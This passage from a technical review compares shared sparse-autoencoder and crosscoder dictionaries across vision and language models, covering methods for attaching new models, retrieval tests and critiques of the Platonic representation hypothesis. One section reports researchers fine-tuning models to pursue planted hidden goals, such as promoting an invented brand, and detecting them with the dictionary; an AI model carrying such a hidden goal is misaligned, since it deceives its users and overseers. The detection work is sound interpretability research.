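| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | The model presents itself as ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Similar to Qwen3-8B |

The last three rows come from a second crosscoder, trained on GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model. All five latents had an exclusivity score of 5. Across 30 prompts, steering the Qwen and Llama latents strongly affected their own model and had almost no effect on the other. The DeepSeek result is only a partial replication, since that model is built on a Qwen3 model. The copyright latent is perhaps the best evidence that the method is useful, because the researchers had not known about that difference beforehand. Suppressing it removed the refusals, but the model then mostly produced invented text instead of the protected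 work.

Most reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The partition reserves about 6,550 latents for each model regardless of how much the models differ, so this number does not measure the difference between them. The results also varied between training runs, with all three random seeds producing the Communist Party latent in Qwen but only two producing the American exceptionalism latent in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to screen for candidate differences and then testing each one separately.

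Qwen's direction for taking the Chinese Communist Party's side is "exclusive" only in the sense that Llama's activation space has no direct linear counterpart to it. Llama has certainly learned about the Party from its training text.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) argues that BatchTopK, designated shared latents and reserved latents all miss the small changes made by narrow fine-tuning, such as training on a false fact or a secret word, because a rare and weak feature hardly affects the reconstruction error. It adds a loss term that trains the non-shared latents to predict the difference A₂ − A₁ between the two models' activations. This difference is meaningful for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for ViT and DINOv2, whose coordinates do not correspond.

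### One shared dictionary and several private ones

The objection of Zhu and Luo that a USAE aligns only the numbering of its latents applies to every method with a separate dictionary for each model. Their alternative, the gated bottleneck sparse autoencoder (GB-SAE), is meant to provide one shared direction per concept, which a researcher could take from one model and reuse in another. It works as follows:

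1. A random linear projection turns each model's activation into a vector aᵢ of 768 numbers. Training never changes these projections.
2. One encoder, the same for every model, converts aᵢ into a code Zᵢ with 6,144 latents, of which at most 32 are active.
3. A gate g contains one learned number between 0 and 1 for each latent. It splits the code into a shared part, gZᵢ, and a private part, (1 − g)Zᵢ.
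4. A single shared dictionary D decodes the shared part, and model i's private dictionary Pᵢ decodes the rest.

âᵢ = (gZᵢ)D + ((1 − g)Zᵢ)Pᵢ

The loss contains the full reconstruction error and the error of the shared part alone. The second error keeps the model from relying too heavily on the private dictionaries for reconstruction. An alignment term lowers the loss when the models have similar shared codes on the same patch. A final term, the average of g(1 − g), pushes every gate value towards 0 or 1.

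| Model | R², shared and private | R², shared only |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SigLIP | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.53 |

These scores are for the projected activations. Mapping the reconstructions back to the original spaces leaves the total at 0.60 and gives a shared mean of 0.55, so the overall shared score is about 0.54. The private dictionaries alone explain about 0.11.

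Zhu and Luo set GB-SAE's shared score of 0.54 beside USAE's cross-reconstruction score of 0.20, but the two scores measure different things. GB-SAE computes each code from the same activation that it then reconstructs, so its shared score measures self-reconstruction with only part of the dictionary. The fair comparison is between GB-SAE's 0.60 and USAE's self-reconstruction score of 0.61, which are practically equal.

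The retrieval test is better evidence that the shared part captures something common to the models. The researchers reconstructed each image with the shared dictionary, averaged the reconstruction over the image's patches, and searched for the most similar reconstruction from another model. The shared reconstructions did up to a hundred times better than the projected activations or the private reconstructions, which both performed at about chance.

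Retrieval was poor in absolute terms. With four models and about 5,000 images, the right image ranked first 3% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance, and was among the first 50 in 21% of cases. SPARC shares only the numbering of its latents across models, but it did far better in Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' retrieval test between CLIP and DINOv2. Although the two tests used different models and datasets, retrieval evidently does not require shared directions.

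Retrieval improved greatly when Zhu and Luo trained a linear layer on top of each representation.

| Representation | Same image ranked first | Another image of the same class ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Projected activations | 96% | 48% |
| USAE reconstructions | 91% | 44% |
| SPARC reconstructions | 47% | 52% |
| GB-SAE shared reconstructions | 99% | 57% |

The projected activations, which were useless without training, reached 96% with it. The models therefore share much linearly recoverable information, which the random projections merely leave in different orientations. GB-SAE's lead is hard to interpret because Zhu and Luo describe its representation as a fusion that averages reconstructions. If the average includes several models, each item's representation contains information from more than one of them, while the other methods must match one model to another.

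### Shared numbers or shared directions

GB-SAE has its own difficulty, because its shared dictionary must output the same vector for two models whenever their shared codes for a patch are identical. That vector is supposed to reconstruct two different targets, since the random projections do not align the models' spaces, as Zhu and Luo point out.

Suppose two models, P and Q, both encode whether a property is present in a patch. After centring, P's projected activation is (1, 0) when the property is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent, while Q's is (0, 1) or (0, −1). With identical codes, the best single output for both models is (0.5, 0.5) when the property is present and (−0.5, −0.5) when it is absent. The squared error for each model is 0.5 out of a variance of 1, so R² is 0.5. A USAE with one private direction per model would reach an R² of 1 on both.

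For N models with identical codes and equal variance, the best common output is the average of their activations, and the highest possible mean R² is:

(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Here ρ is the average dot product of two models' centred activations for the same patch, divided by their variance. ρ would be 1 if the projected spaces were perfectly aligned. With random projections into 768 dimensions, ρ is typically within 0.04 of zero, so the limit is about 0.33 for three models and 0.25 for four. If ρ is zero, unequal variances don't change the limit.

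Zhu and Luo report about 0.54 in both cases. Their models' shared codes must therefore differ considerably, either in which latents are active or in how strongly they activate. This is possible because the gate classifies a latent as shared or private regardless of how many models use it. ViT and DINOv2 could each represent dogs with a different "shared" latent. Counting how often each model activates each shared latent would show how common this is.

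The researchers' ablations fit this explanation. Giving more weight to the shared reconstruction error substantially weakened retrieval between models, while giving more weight to alignment made reconstruction worse. This trade-off is expected if identical codes force the dictionary to average several unrelated directions.

Learned projections could reduce the conflict by first rotating the models' spaces into alignment, and Zhu and Luo trained the projection when they later applied GB-SAE to CLIP. But a concept may not have a single direction even in a space trained for agreement. *Same Concept, Different Directions*, published in June 2026, examined four models that, like CLIP, place images and captions in a common space. The researchers trained one SAE on the image vectors and another on the caption vectors, then paired latents that were active on matching images and captions.

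In CLIP, the values of an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58. The cosine was 0.50 for a pair of latents about policemen. Across all four models, the directions were clearly different even among pairs with correlations of at least 0.8. The decoder directions are only estimates of the models' own feature directions, so some of the difference may come from SAE training. But the paper proves that, with sparse enough features and enough latents, reconstruction is better with a separate latent for each direction, even when two directions represent the same concept.

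The formula for two models gives a rough idea of how much variance is lost by forcing such directions together. With a cosine of 0.58, the best single direction captures (1 + 0.58)/2, or 79%, of the variance that baseball contributes to the image and caption vectors. It would capture 50% if the two directions were unrelated, while private directions would capture all of it.

Sharing only the numbering of latents is therefore less of a defect than Zhu and Luo suggest, because separate directions for each model let it keep its own geometry. A single dictionary is more compact and easier to reuse, but it requires activation spaces that are already aligned, and random projections do not align them.

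## Adding a new model to a finished dictionary

Describing a dictionary's latents takes much more work than training the dictionary, and a SharedSAE has 32,768 latents. If every new model required retraining, the latents would get new numbers and the old descriptions would no longer apply. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) calls this repeated work a "transparency tax". Adding new models without changing the dictionary would avoid most of this work.

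### Attaching a model to SharedSAE

Ognev and colleagues attach a new model as follows:

1. Freeze the encoders and dictionaries of the old models.
2. Run the new model on the same text and record its activations at the ends of the stored windows. Where its tokens don't fit a window, leave that position out of its loss.
3. Select K latents for each position. Half of the time the old models select them together, and otherwise the new model selects them alone.
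4. Use the new model's own scores for those latents as its code, and reconstruct its activation from that code.
5. Adjust only the new model's encoder, dictionary and offsets.

Latent 17 keeps its directions in the old models and gains one in the new model. For a dictionary built from three models, attaching a new model took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU, compared with about four hours for the main training run.

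To test the procedure, the researchers trained a dictionary on three of their four models and then attached the fourth, repeating this with each model left out in turn. The scores below are for the attached model when it selects its latents without the other models.

| Attached model | R² | Relative to a dedicated SAE with similar training | Relative to a fully trained dedicated SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
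| Qwen3 | 0.793 | 97% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.769 | 98% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.776 | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.812 | 98% | 94% |

The published percentages, in the third column, match a comparison with dedicated SAEs that had made about eight passes over the data, as the attached models had. That is a fair comparison of methods, but the last column is a better guide to what a user loses. Under joint selection, the attached models reached 98% to nearly 100% of the R² they had when all four models trained together, so adding them later reduced R² only slightly.

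Ognev and colleagues then attached three other models to the four-model dictionary. Qwen3.5-2B has the most difficult architecture of the three, because three of every four blocks use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. It reached an R² of 0.779, or 97% of its dedicated SAE's score. In a second run, only the old models selected features during training. Reconstruction was just as good when they also selected the features afterward, but R² fell to 0.349 when Qwen3.5 had to select them alone. The solo steps, in which the new model selects features by itself during training, therefore matter here too, as they did for Gemma in joint training.

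Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat-trained version of one of the four original models, and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B both reached about 101% of their dedicated SAEs' scores. This is probably because the dedicated SAEs were still improving, not because an old dictionary suits a model better than its own. The Llama result is the least surprising of the three, since the dictionary had already been trained on its base model.

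The attached models use the latents much as the old ones do. In the leave-one-out tests, the median correlation between a latent's values in the attached model and in an old model was 0.785, the same as when all four models trained together. There is less evidence that the latents' descriptions still apply in attached models, and it comes mainly from six latents with known meanings. These responded to similar passages in Qwen3.5, Llama-Instruct and Hunyuan, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.99.

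### Linear alignment

A cheaper route is to translate the new model's activations into a space that already has labels. Puri and colleagues start from a published, labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents. They run 500,000 short texts through both Gemma and the new model and keep each unit's highest value in each text, which avoids having to match tokens. If A holds the new model's values and C holds the latents' values, with one row per text, they look for the matrix T that minimises

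‖A − CTᵀ‖, subject to TTᵀ = I

The constraint allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. This method, called orthogonal Procrustes, describes every unit of the new model as a mixture of labelled latents. Multiplying T by a vector that selects the chess latent gives a direction for chess in the new model, which a researcher can use to search for related neurons or steer the model.

When given example sentences for one of 454 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons with reliable descriptions, the search nearly always ranked that neuron first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The published chance level of 0.015 is for a choice among 454 neurons, which is much easier than searching a whole layer. Translating single latents was less accurate. When the researchers used a translated latent to find the texts that activate the original, average precision ranged from 0.36 to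 0.49 across models and layers, against 0.046 by chance.

Steering also varied in effectiveness, achieving about 24% of the possible increase in texts expressing the chosen concept for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, and 85% for Llama when applied to five layers at once.

Ognev and colleagues adapted Puri and colleagues' method to reconstruct activations, which it was not designed to do. They fitted a linear map from the new model's activations to Qwen3's, computed the code with Qwen3's frozen encoder, and used a second map to convert Qwen3's reconstruction back to the new model's activation space. They report results for regularised regression, which did better here than Procrustes.

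### Attaching only a dictionary

Wu and Che fit even less when they add a model. Their reference atlas is a shared dictionary trained on four models, whose activations together determine the code Z. To attach a fifth model, they keep Z fixed and fit only a new dictionary D, so that ZD predicts the fifth model's activations. The fifth model has no encoder, so all four original models have to process every text that a researcher wants to examine.

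When attached to the finished dictionary, Mistral-7B had an R² of 0.41 and Qwen2.5-7B had 0.27. In the other version of the atlas, where both were panel members, they scored 0.65 and 0.47. Replacing Qwen's activations with the predicted ones gave a KL divergence of 1.25, about seven times the value when Qwen was a panel member.

Wu and Che use the poor fit by training a second, smaller SAE on what the atlas fails to predict. They tested this method by fine-tuning both models to pursue planted goals, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. The latent that best separated the affected texts from ordinary ones always concerned the planted goal. On Mistral, the first relevant latent ranked 12th on average in a dedicated SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. Those two methods needed 400 million tokens of training for each new model, while the atlas needed about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts.

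However, the second SAE's latents need new descriptions, and they may represent features that the panel models also have. The atlas left 53% of Qwen's variance unexplained even when Qwen was in the panel, so much of the unexplained variance may come from features that the models share but the atlas has no latents for.

Ognev and colleagues ran both rival routes on their own frozen dictionaries.

| Route | Gemma-3, R² relative to dedicated SAE | Qwen3.5, R² relative to dedicated SAE | Gemma-3, correlation with old models | Qwen3.5, correlation with old models |
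|---|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder and dictionary | 98% | 97% | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Linear alignment | 69% | 67% | 0.722 | 0.757 |
| New dictionary only | 80% | 88% | – | – |

Linear alignment reconstructs the new model's activations poorly, largely because it discards whatever in them does not help to predict Qwen3's. It still selects roughly the right latents. The dictionary-only scores are more impressive than they look, because that method predicts the new model's activation from another model's code without using the activation itself as input.

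### One dense space with one autoencoder

In the common space of Kim and colleagues, a new model needs only its own pair of linear maps, or adapters, and the single SAE stays as it is. After training on Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, the researchers froze everything and fitted a pair of adapters for OLMo-2-7B. If z is OLMo's position in the common space for some text and c is the average position of the four source models, the loss is

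OLMo's self-reconstruction error + ‖z − c‖²

With 10,000 text positions, OLMo's representation of a text was already correctly matched to another model's representation of the same text 99.6% of the time. OLMo's active latents also overlapped with those of the source models as much as the source models' latents overlapped with one another.

The SAE left 10.6% of the variance unexplained on OLMo, compared with 13.2% to 14.5% on the four source models. This error covers only what reaches the common space, so the lower figure does not mean the SAE suits OLMo better. Mapping activations into the common space and back through the adapters preserves 98% to 99% of the variance for the source models but only 73% for OLMo. Part of that loss is probably due to OLMo's activations having 4,096 numbers while the common space has 3,072.

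To measure usefulness, Kim and colleagues compared the shared SAE with a native (dedicated) SAE and with setting the activation to zero. For OLMo, cross-entropy rose by 0.398 nats with the shared SAE, 0.128 with the native one and 4.485 with zeros. The share of the native SAE's utility that the shared one keeps is therefore

(4.485 − 0.398) / (4.485 − 0.128) = 93.8%

The source models kept 95.7% to 98.8% of their performance, measured against a baseline that zeroes the activation. Zeroing does so much damage that these percentages make the method look better than it is. The shared SAE raised OLMo's cross-entropy three times as much as OLMo's native SAE did. OLMo had also passed the compatibility test that excluded Gemma and Mistral, so its success doesn't show that every model could be added to the dictionary.

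### CLIP and the gated dictionary

Zhu and Luo added CLIP's image encoder to GB-SAE, their dictionary with shared and private parts. They froze GB-SAE's own encoder, gate and shared dictionary, and trained a private dictionary for CLIP and a linear projection into the autoencoder. The original models had used a fixed random projection instead.

The reused shared dictionary alone explained only about half of the variance in CLIP's activations, with an R² of 0.48 or 0.50 depending on the weight of the shared reconstruction error. Together with CLIP's new private dictionary, it reached 0.83. The original models had averaged about 0.54 and 0.60, so CLIP relies on its private dictionary much more than they did.

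Even that half may be an overestimate. GB-SAE's loss compares reconstructions with projected activations, and because the projection was trainable here, it could lower the error by suppressing whatever the frozen dictionary reconstructs badly. If the published R² is also computed on projected activations, it overstates how much of CLIP's original activation the dictionary captures. R² also doesn't measure whether a latent means the same thing in both models, since a trainable projection could map CLIP's representation of dogs to a latent that meant something else in ViT.

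### A real match or a flexible fit

Attaching Hunyuan partly answers the objection that joint training itself creates the agreement between models. Hunyuan had no influence on which latents SharedSAE learned, yet those latents describe its activations about as well as its own SAE does, so they are evidently not just a compromise that works for the original four models.

But Ognev and colleagues still fitted Hunyuan's encoder and dictionary to the old models' selections. Even for Gemma-3, the smallest of their models, these parts have about 75 million adjustable weights. With that many weights, an encoder may be able to compute a latent from information that is merely present in the activation. For instance, a language model's activation usually identifies the current token, so an encoder could learn to detect the word "free" even if the model has no separate feature for it.

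Linear alignment is some evidence against this explanation. Its maps for Gemma have about 5 million weights, and the researchers fitted them to raw activations, not to selected latents. The correlation with the old models, excluding Qwen3, was still 0.722. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on training an encoder to imitate the old selections, although a linear map can also rely on information the model never uses.

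Ognev and colleagues also shuffled latents of similar frequency a hundred times, and the correlations fell to about zero. This rules out chance, but because they shuffled the latents after training, no encoder could adapt to the wrong ones.

A stricter control would train SharedSAE on copies of the old models with random weights, freeze that dictionary, and attach a normally trained model by the same procedure. Untrained networks still process the text, so the dictionary's latents would respond to parts of it, probably often particular tokens, but not to features learned in training. If the new model's R² and solo correlations were nearly as high as before, the flexibility of the fit would be the better explanation. A large drop would suggest that the old latents really do match the new model's features.

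Steering can test whether the new model uses a direction. Wu and Che found atlas latents that distinguished refusals from compliance, then added the corresponding directions from the attached dictionaries to Mistral's and Qwen's activations. With ten latents, Mistral's refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 28% to 58%, and Qwen's rose from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. They had fitted both dictionaries only on neutral text, so the fit could not have been tailored to refusals. Repeating the test with random latents of equal strength would show how much of the effect depends on which latents are chosen.

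## What a shared dictionary shows about common features

If one list of latents can reconstruct both ViT and DINOv2, it is tempting to conclude that the two networks have the same features. That conclusion combines four claims, each stronger than the one before it:

1. One model's activations contain information about the other's.
2. Latent 17 responds to the same property of the input in both models.
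3. Each model itself represents that property as a feature.
4. Both models use the feature in the same way.

A positive cross-reconstruction score on new inputs establishes only the first claim, and only if the latents were selected using the source model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues go further and conclude that their dictionary reveals representations that "transcend the specifics of any single model".

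### The Platonic hypothesis and its critics

The strongest argument for common features comes from research outside sparse autoencoders. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) surveyed many cases in which networks have come to represent data in more similar ways over time. They also showed that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly agree on which data points are close together. They explain this by proposing that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, a shared dictionary would list part of what that model contains, and we should expect networks to agree.

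*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis that every image or text comes from a point in one underlying space, and that a network learns to recover that point from the observation. Using sparse dictionaries also requires assuming that only a few of the underlying factors are present in any one observation.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined the comparison between images and text. The original test used 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, a vision model picks the ten most similar images, a language model picks the ten most similar captions, and the score is the share of those images whose captions are also picked. DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA scored 0.135, against about 0.01 by chance. When they searched for the most similar images and captions among 15 million pairs,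 the score fell to 0.008.

That is still far above chance, but the two models now share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, so the models agree because there are few alternatives. In a large collection, the vision model's closest matches are cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Using stronger language models and richer captions did not eliminate this difference.

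This result is a problem mainly for dictionaries that combine images with captions, as SPARC does. It matters less for the USAE, whose three models all process images, and for SharedSAE, whose four all process text, because Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same modality held up in larger collections. Still, the result shows that a test with few alternatives can easily make coarse agreement look like identity.

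Other critics question the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrated similarity scores against chance, which removed most of the evidence for global convergence but not the evidence that networks agree on which inputs are near neighbours. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the reported link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

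Another reason for caution is that two networks can score as similar because of their architecture and inputs, without any learned features. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, ignoring rotation and overall scale. Trained models scored 0.612 on average, while models with random weights scored 0.864.

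Usama and Chang also found more similarity on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). If networks converge because they represent the world correctly, they should be more similar on the problems that most solved. This was true for mathematics, with 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones, so the finding depends on the subject.

### Features that occur together

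A shared dictionary can give two models a common latent even if they have no feature in common. Suppose model P has a feature for grass but not green, and model Q has a feature for green but not grass. Each model's activation is 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. Grass and green usually appear together in ordinary photographs, as in the first row of this invented example.

| 1,000 test patches | Grass and green | Grass, not green | Green, not grass | Neither | Cross-reconstruction R² |
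|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 190 | 10 | 10 | 790 | 0.875 |
| Balanced set | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | −1 |

The dictionary can use one latent for both features because each model has its own encoder. P's encoder activates the latent on grass, Q's activates it on green, and self-reconstruction is perfect for both. When Q's dictionary decodes P's code, the result is wrong on only 20 of the 1,000 ordinary patches. The squared distances of Q's activations from their average total 160, so R² is 1 − 20/160, or 0.875.

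The latent would also look shared on the other measures. It fires 200 times for each model, which gives a firing entropy of 1, and its co-fire proportion is 190/200, or 0.95. Its strongest examples would mostly be green lawns in both models, so a person would probably label it "grass" and count it as a common feature.

Separating the two features would barely reduce the training loss. If each had its own latent, Q's dictionary could shrink its prediction slightly when decoding P's grass latent, but this would raise the cross-reconstruction R² only to 0.879. The extra latent could reduce the loss much more elsewhere.

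Data in which one property appears without the other would reveal the difference. On the balanced set, which has equal numbers of all four combinations, R² drops to −1, although neither the networks nor the dictionary has changed. A researcher could also edit photographs, turning a lawn brown without changing its texture or painting a car green. If the latent stays active for P on the brown lawn but switches off for Q, the two models don't have the same feature. Adding more ordinary photographs would not help, because they would contain the same mixture of the two properties.

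Philosophers call a general version of this the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs with both grass and green things, correlation does not settle whether it represents grass, green, or "grass or green". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't resolve the problem because they depend on covariance.

The USAE's brown-grass latent may be a real example, since some models' artificial images for it contained birds. Similar confusions occur within a single network. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) shows that a latent for park benches in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-text model, is also active on the surrounding grass.

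To reduce such errors, Liao and colleagues first group nearby patches that the model's attention connects. During training, they then penalise latents that cover only part of a group or are active in several unrelated groups. At one layer, this raised the overlap between latents and the matching image regions from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. At another layer, the share of latents with consistent meanings in images and text rose by about 4%. The approach can separate a bench from the lawn around it, but not grass from its colour, because the grass and its colour occupy the same patches.

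### An objective that rewards agreement

Joint training creates some of the agreement that researchers later measure. To find out how much, Ognev and colleagues trained a version of SharedSAE without the cross-reconstruction loss, using the same smaller set-up they had used to test individual parts of the method.

| Measure | With cross-reconstruction loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reconstruction, relative to dedicated SAEs | 0.945 | 0.943 |
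| Cross-reconstruction R² | 0.602 | 0.042 |
| Median correlation of a latent's values between models | 0.874 | 0.698 |
| Top positions common to all four models, out of 50 | 20 | 10 |

The two dictionaries reconstruct each model equally well, but only one can also reconstruct one model's activations from another's. Good reconstruction of each model is therefore not enough to produce latents that transfer between models. Researchers have to train for transfer, so they can't treat all of the resulting agreement as a discovery about the networks.

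But the same experiment also supports the idea of common features. Forcing the four models' latents to agree did not make self-reconstruction worse, though it should have if the models had little in common. The pressure needed was also small, since halving the weight of the cross-reconstruction loss in a version without solo selection lowered the cross-reconstruction R² only from 0.595 to 0.589.

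The correlation of 0.698 probably overstates how much the models would agree without joint selection. Half of the training steps still used joint selection, which forces the models to use the same latents. The measurement probably used it too, which raises such correlations.

The cross-reconstruction score of 0.042, however, probably understates the remaining agreement. Unlike correlation, R² falls when a latent's values have a different scale in each model, and SharedSAE's single ratio for the whole code can't correct these differences for each latent. Fitting one scale per latent after training would show how much of the drop disappears.

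The training objective also cannot create information that the source model lacks. The affine maps between raw activations showed that the language models share much linearly predictable information even without a dictionary. The objective mainly affects how the latents divide up this information.

Ognev and colleagues also tested their method on three artificial models, with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions, in which they had planted the same 512 concepts. The shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs with free matching did, whereas recovery collapsed in a control without sharing. The method can therefore find common features when they exist. The test does not cover near misses like grass and green, because every planted concept was identical in all three models.

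The objective also affects how many exclusive latents a dictionary contains. Ognev and colleagues took 66 latents that seemed exclusive to one model and checked whether the other models also responded at the 50 positions where each latent was strongest in its own model. For this check they used the encoders' raw scores, before TopK removed any. Only 24 of these latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

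This does not mean that 99.93% of the networks' features are common. Thasarathan and colleagues point out that joint training favours concepts that every model represents well, because these reduce the total loss most. Features found in only one model may not get a latent. Such features could account for some of the roughly 20% of the variance that SharedSAE leaves unexplained.

### Many dictionaries can fit both models

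Suppose that a researcher has ruled out confusions like grass and green and measured agreement fairly. The latents might still not be the features that the networks themselves represent, since many different dictionaries can pass the transfer test. If a matrix M converts P's activations into Q's, then:

A_Q = A_P M

Take any dictionary D for P, with code Z and reconstruction error E:

A_P = ZD + E

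Multiplying both sides by M gives:

A_Q = Z(DM) + EM

DM is therefore a dictionary for Q that works with the same code. If M is invertible, Q's encoder can also undo the conversion and compute Z from Q's own activation. This argument holds whether or not the directions in D are P's real features.

For example, suppose P's real features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a researcher instead finds the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The activation (3, 1) then has the code (2.6, 1.8), which reconstructs it exactly. Let Q's activation be P's, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled, so (3, 1) becomes (−2, 6). The same conversion turns the two wrong directions into (−1.6, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.6), and the code still works:

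2.6 × (−1.6, 1.2) + 1.8 × (1.2, 1.6) = (−2, 6)

The real features would transfer equally well. Sparsity can be a reason to prefer them, because an input with only the first feature, such as (3, 0), needs one latent in the real dictionary and two in the wrong one. But a researcher could find this from P alone. Q receives the same code, so adding Q to the test gives no further reason to choose the real directions.

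Real networks are not exact linear copies of one another, so transfer rules out some dictionaries. A latent that depends on information that Q lacks will not help to reconstruct Q's activations. Transfer can therefore show which part of P's activation space Q also represents, but not which directions within that part are correct.

Ognev and colleagues checked whether latents with similar directions in one model also have similar directions in another. The score was 0.31, against 0.00 for shuffled pairs. This is evidence of common geometry that does not depend on TopK, although the agreement is much weaker than in the latents' activity. The score doesn't solve the problem of choosing a dictionary, because if Q's space were a rotated copy of P's, every dictionary would keep its geometry and score 1.

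### Latents that change with the random seed

If many dictionaries fit the same activations, training may produce a different one each time. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested this using crosscoders with 8,192 latents each, which reconstructed two sets of activations from Pythia-1.4B. They trained each crosscoder from three random seeds and picked the 50 latents whose removal most increased the reconstruction error. They counted a latent as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with a direction in another seed's crosscoder.

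| The two sets of activations | Top latents that recur | With the dominant direction bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| Copies, one with its dominant direction doubled | 3.7% | 83.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% |
| An earlier and the final training checkpoint | 2.7% | 93.0% |

The first row is the most revealing because its two "models" are the same network at the same layer. They share every feature by definition, yet nearly all the top latents change with the seed. Perfect agreement between two sources therefore does not guarantee that a latent represents a feature of either.

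Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. At the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, these activations cause one direction to account for more than 90% of the variance. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct the component along this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel each other in other directions. Each seed leads to a different set of such latents. Removing any one of them upsets the cancellation, which is why they rank as so important.

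The remedy, a bypass, subtracts the dominant component before training, lets the crosscoder reconstruct the rest, and adds the component back afterwards. Subtracting a random direction instead left recurrence among the top-ranked latents at 1% to 3%. Across the whole dictionary, 60% to 73% of latents recurred without the bypass and 66% to 72% with it, so the severe instability was limited to the top-ranked latents. All four tests used a single language model, and crosscoders for different architectures may behave differently.

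SharedSAE should largely avoid this problem because Ognev and colleagues chose layers without massive activations. The risk for the USAE is less clear. Delisle and Tan found that one direction carries 96% of the variance in a middle layer of DINOv2, but the USAE uses the last layer. Dedicated SAEs for that last layer had an R² of about 0.8. If one direction had been as dominant there, their R² would have been at least about 0.96, because SAEs reproduce such a direction almost perfectly.

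Neither Thasarathan and colleagues nor Ognev and colleagues report how many of their latents recur when training is repeated with a new seed. This is a significant omission because ordinary SAEs often learn different latents from different seeds. The three SharedSAE runs had nearly identical R², but they could still have learned different latents, because different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well.

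Recurrence would be useful evidence. In Choi and colleagues' tests on artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with how well a method recovered the true directions, and the equivalent correlation for the latents' values was 0.99. But a method could also make the same mistake every time, and Choi and colleagues caution that consistency alone does not establish recovery.

Choi and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to the encoder, which estimates each code in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, instead searches for a good code for every input before each dictionary update. It also corrects the values for shrinkage and discourages latents with nearly the same direction from being active together. On two vision and two language models, the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different seeds was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for six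 types of SAE. ConSDL takes more computation to train, and they applied it to only one network at a time. Extending it to several networks could show whether it also makes a shared dictionary more reproducible.

Encoder errors can also hide a common feature. In Choi and colleagues' easiest test, a TopK encoder's values had an average correlation of 0.86 with the true values. If two models had exactly the same feature and their encoders made independent errors of this size, the two encoders' values would have a correlation of about 0.86², or 0.74. SharedSAE's median correlation under solo selection is 0.79. A correlation well below 1 is therefore weak evidence that two models represent something different.

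The activations do not determine how detailed a dictionary's features should be, so the number of common features also depends partly on the dictionary's size and type. In CLIP's image encoder, an ordinary SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five related ones, including latents for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. Two networks might share the broad beer-bottle latent even if one responds mainly to bottle necks and the other to bubbles.

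### Whether the models use a latent in the same way

A network's activations can contain information that its later layers don't use. Two networks can therefore represent the same property while only one uses it. They can also both use it, but for different purposes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may need to account for what representations do in a task.

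Ognev and colleagues used steering to look for effects common to all four models. For each of 12 labelled latents, they added its direction to each model's activations while the model continued 16 fixed prompts. They set the steering strength relative to the latent's value on inputs where it is very active. A group of language models then judged whether the labelled concept appeared in the text and how coherent the text was, without knowing the conditions.

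| Steering strength | Increase in the share of texts with the concept | Effect on coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.22 | Little change |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.42 | Clearly worse |
| 4 | About 0.5 | Fluency collapses |

Adding random latents of equal strength changed the share by at most 0.04, so the effect depends on the latent's direction. Latents for geological strata and for text in capitals worked in all four models, and those for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents that detect particular tokens, such as month names, did not work at any strength. A latent can therefore respond to the same word in every model without causing any of them to produce it.

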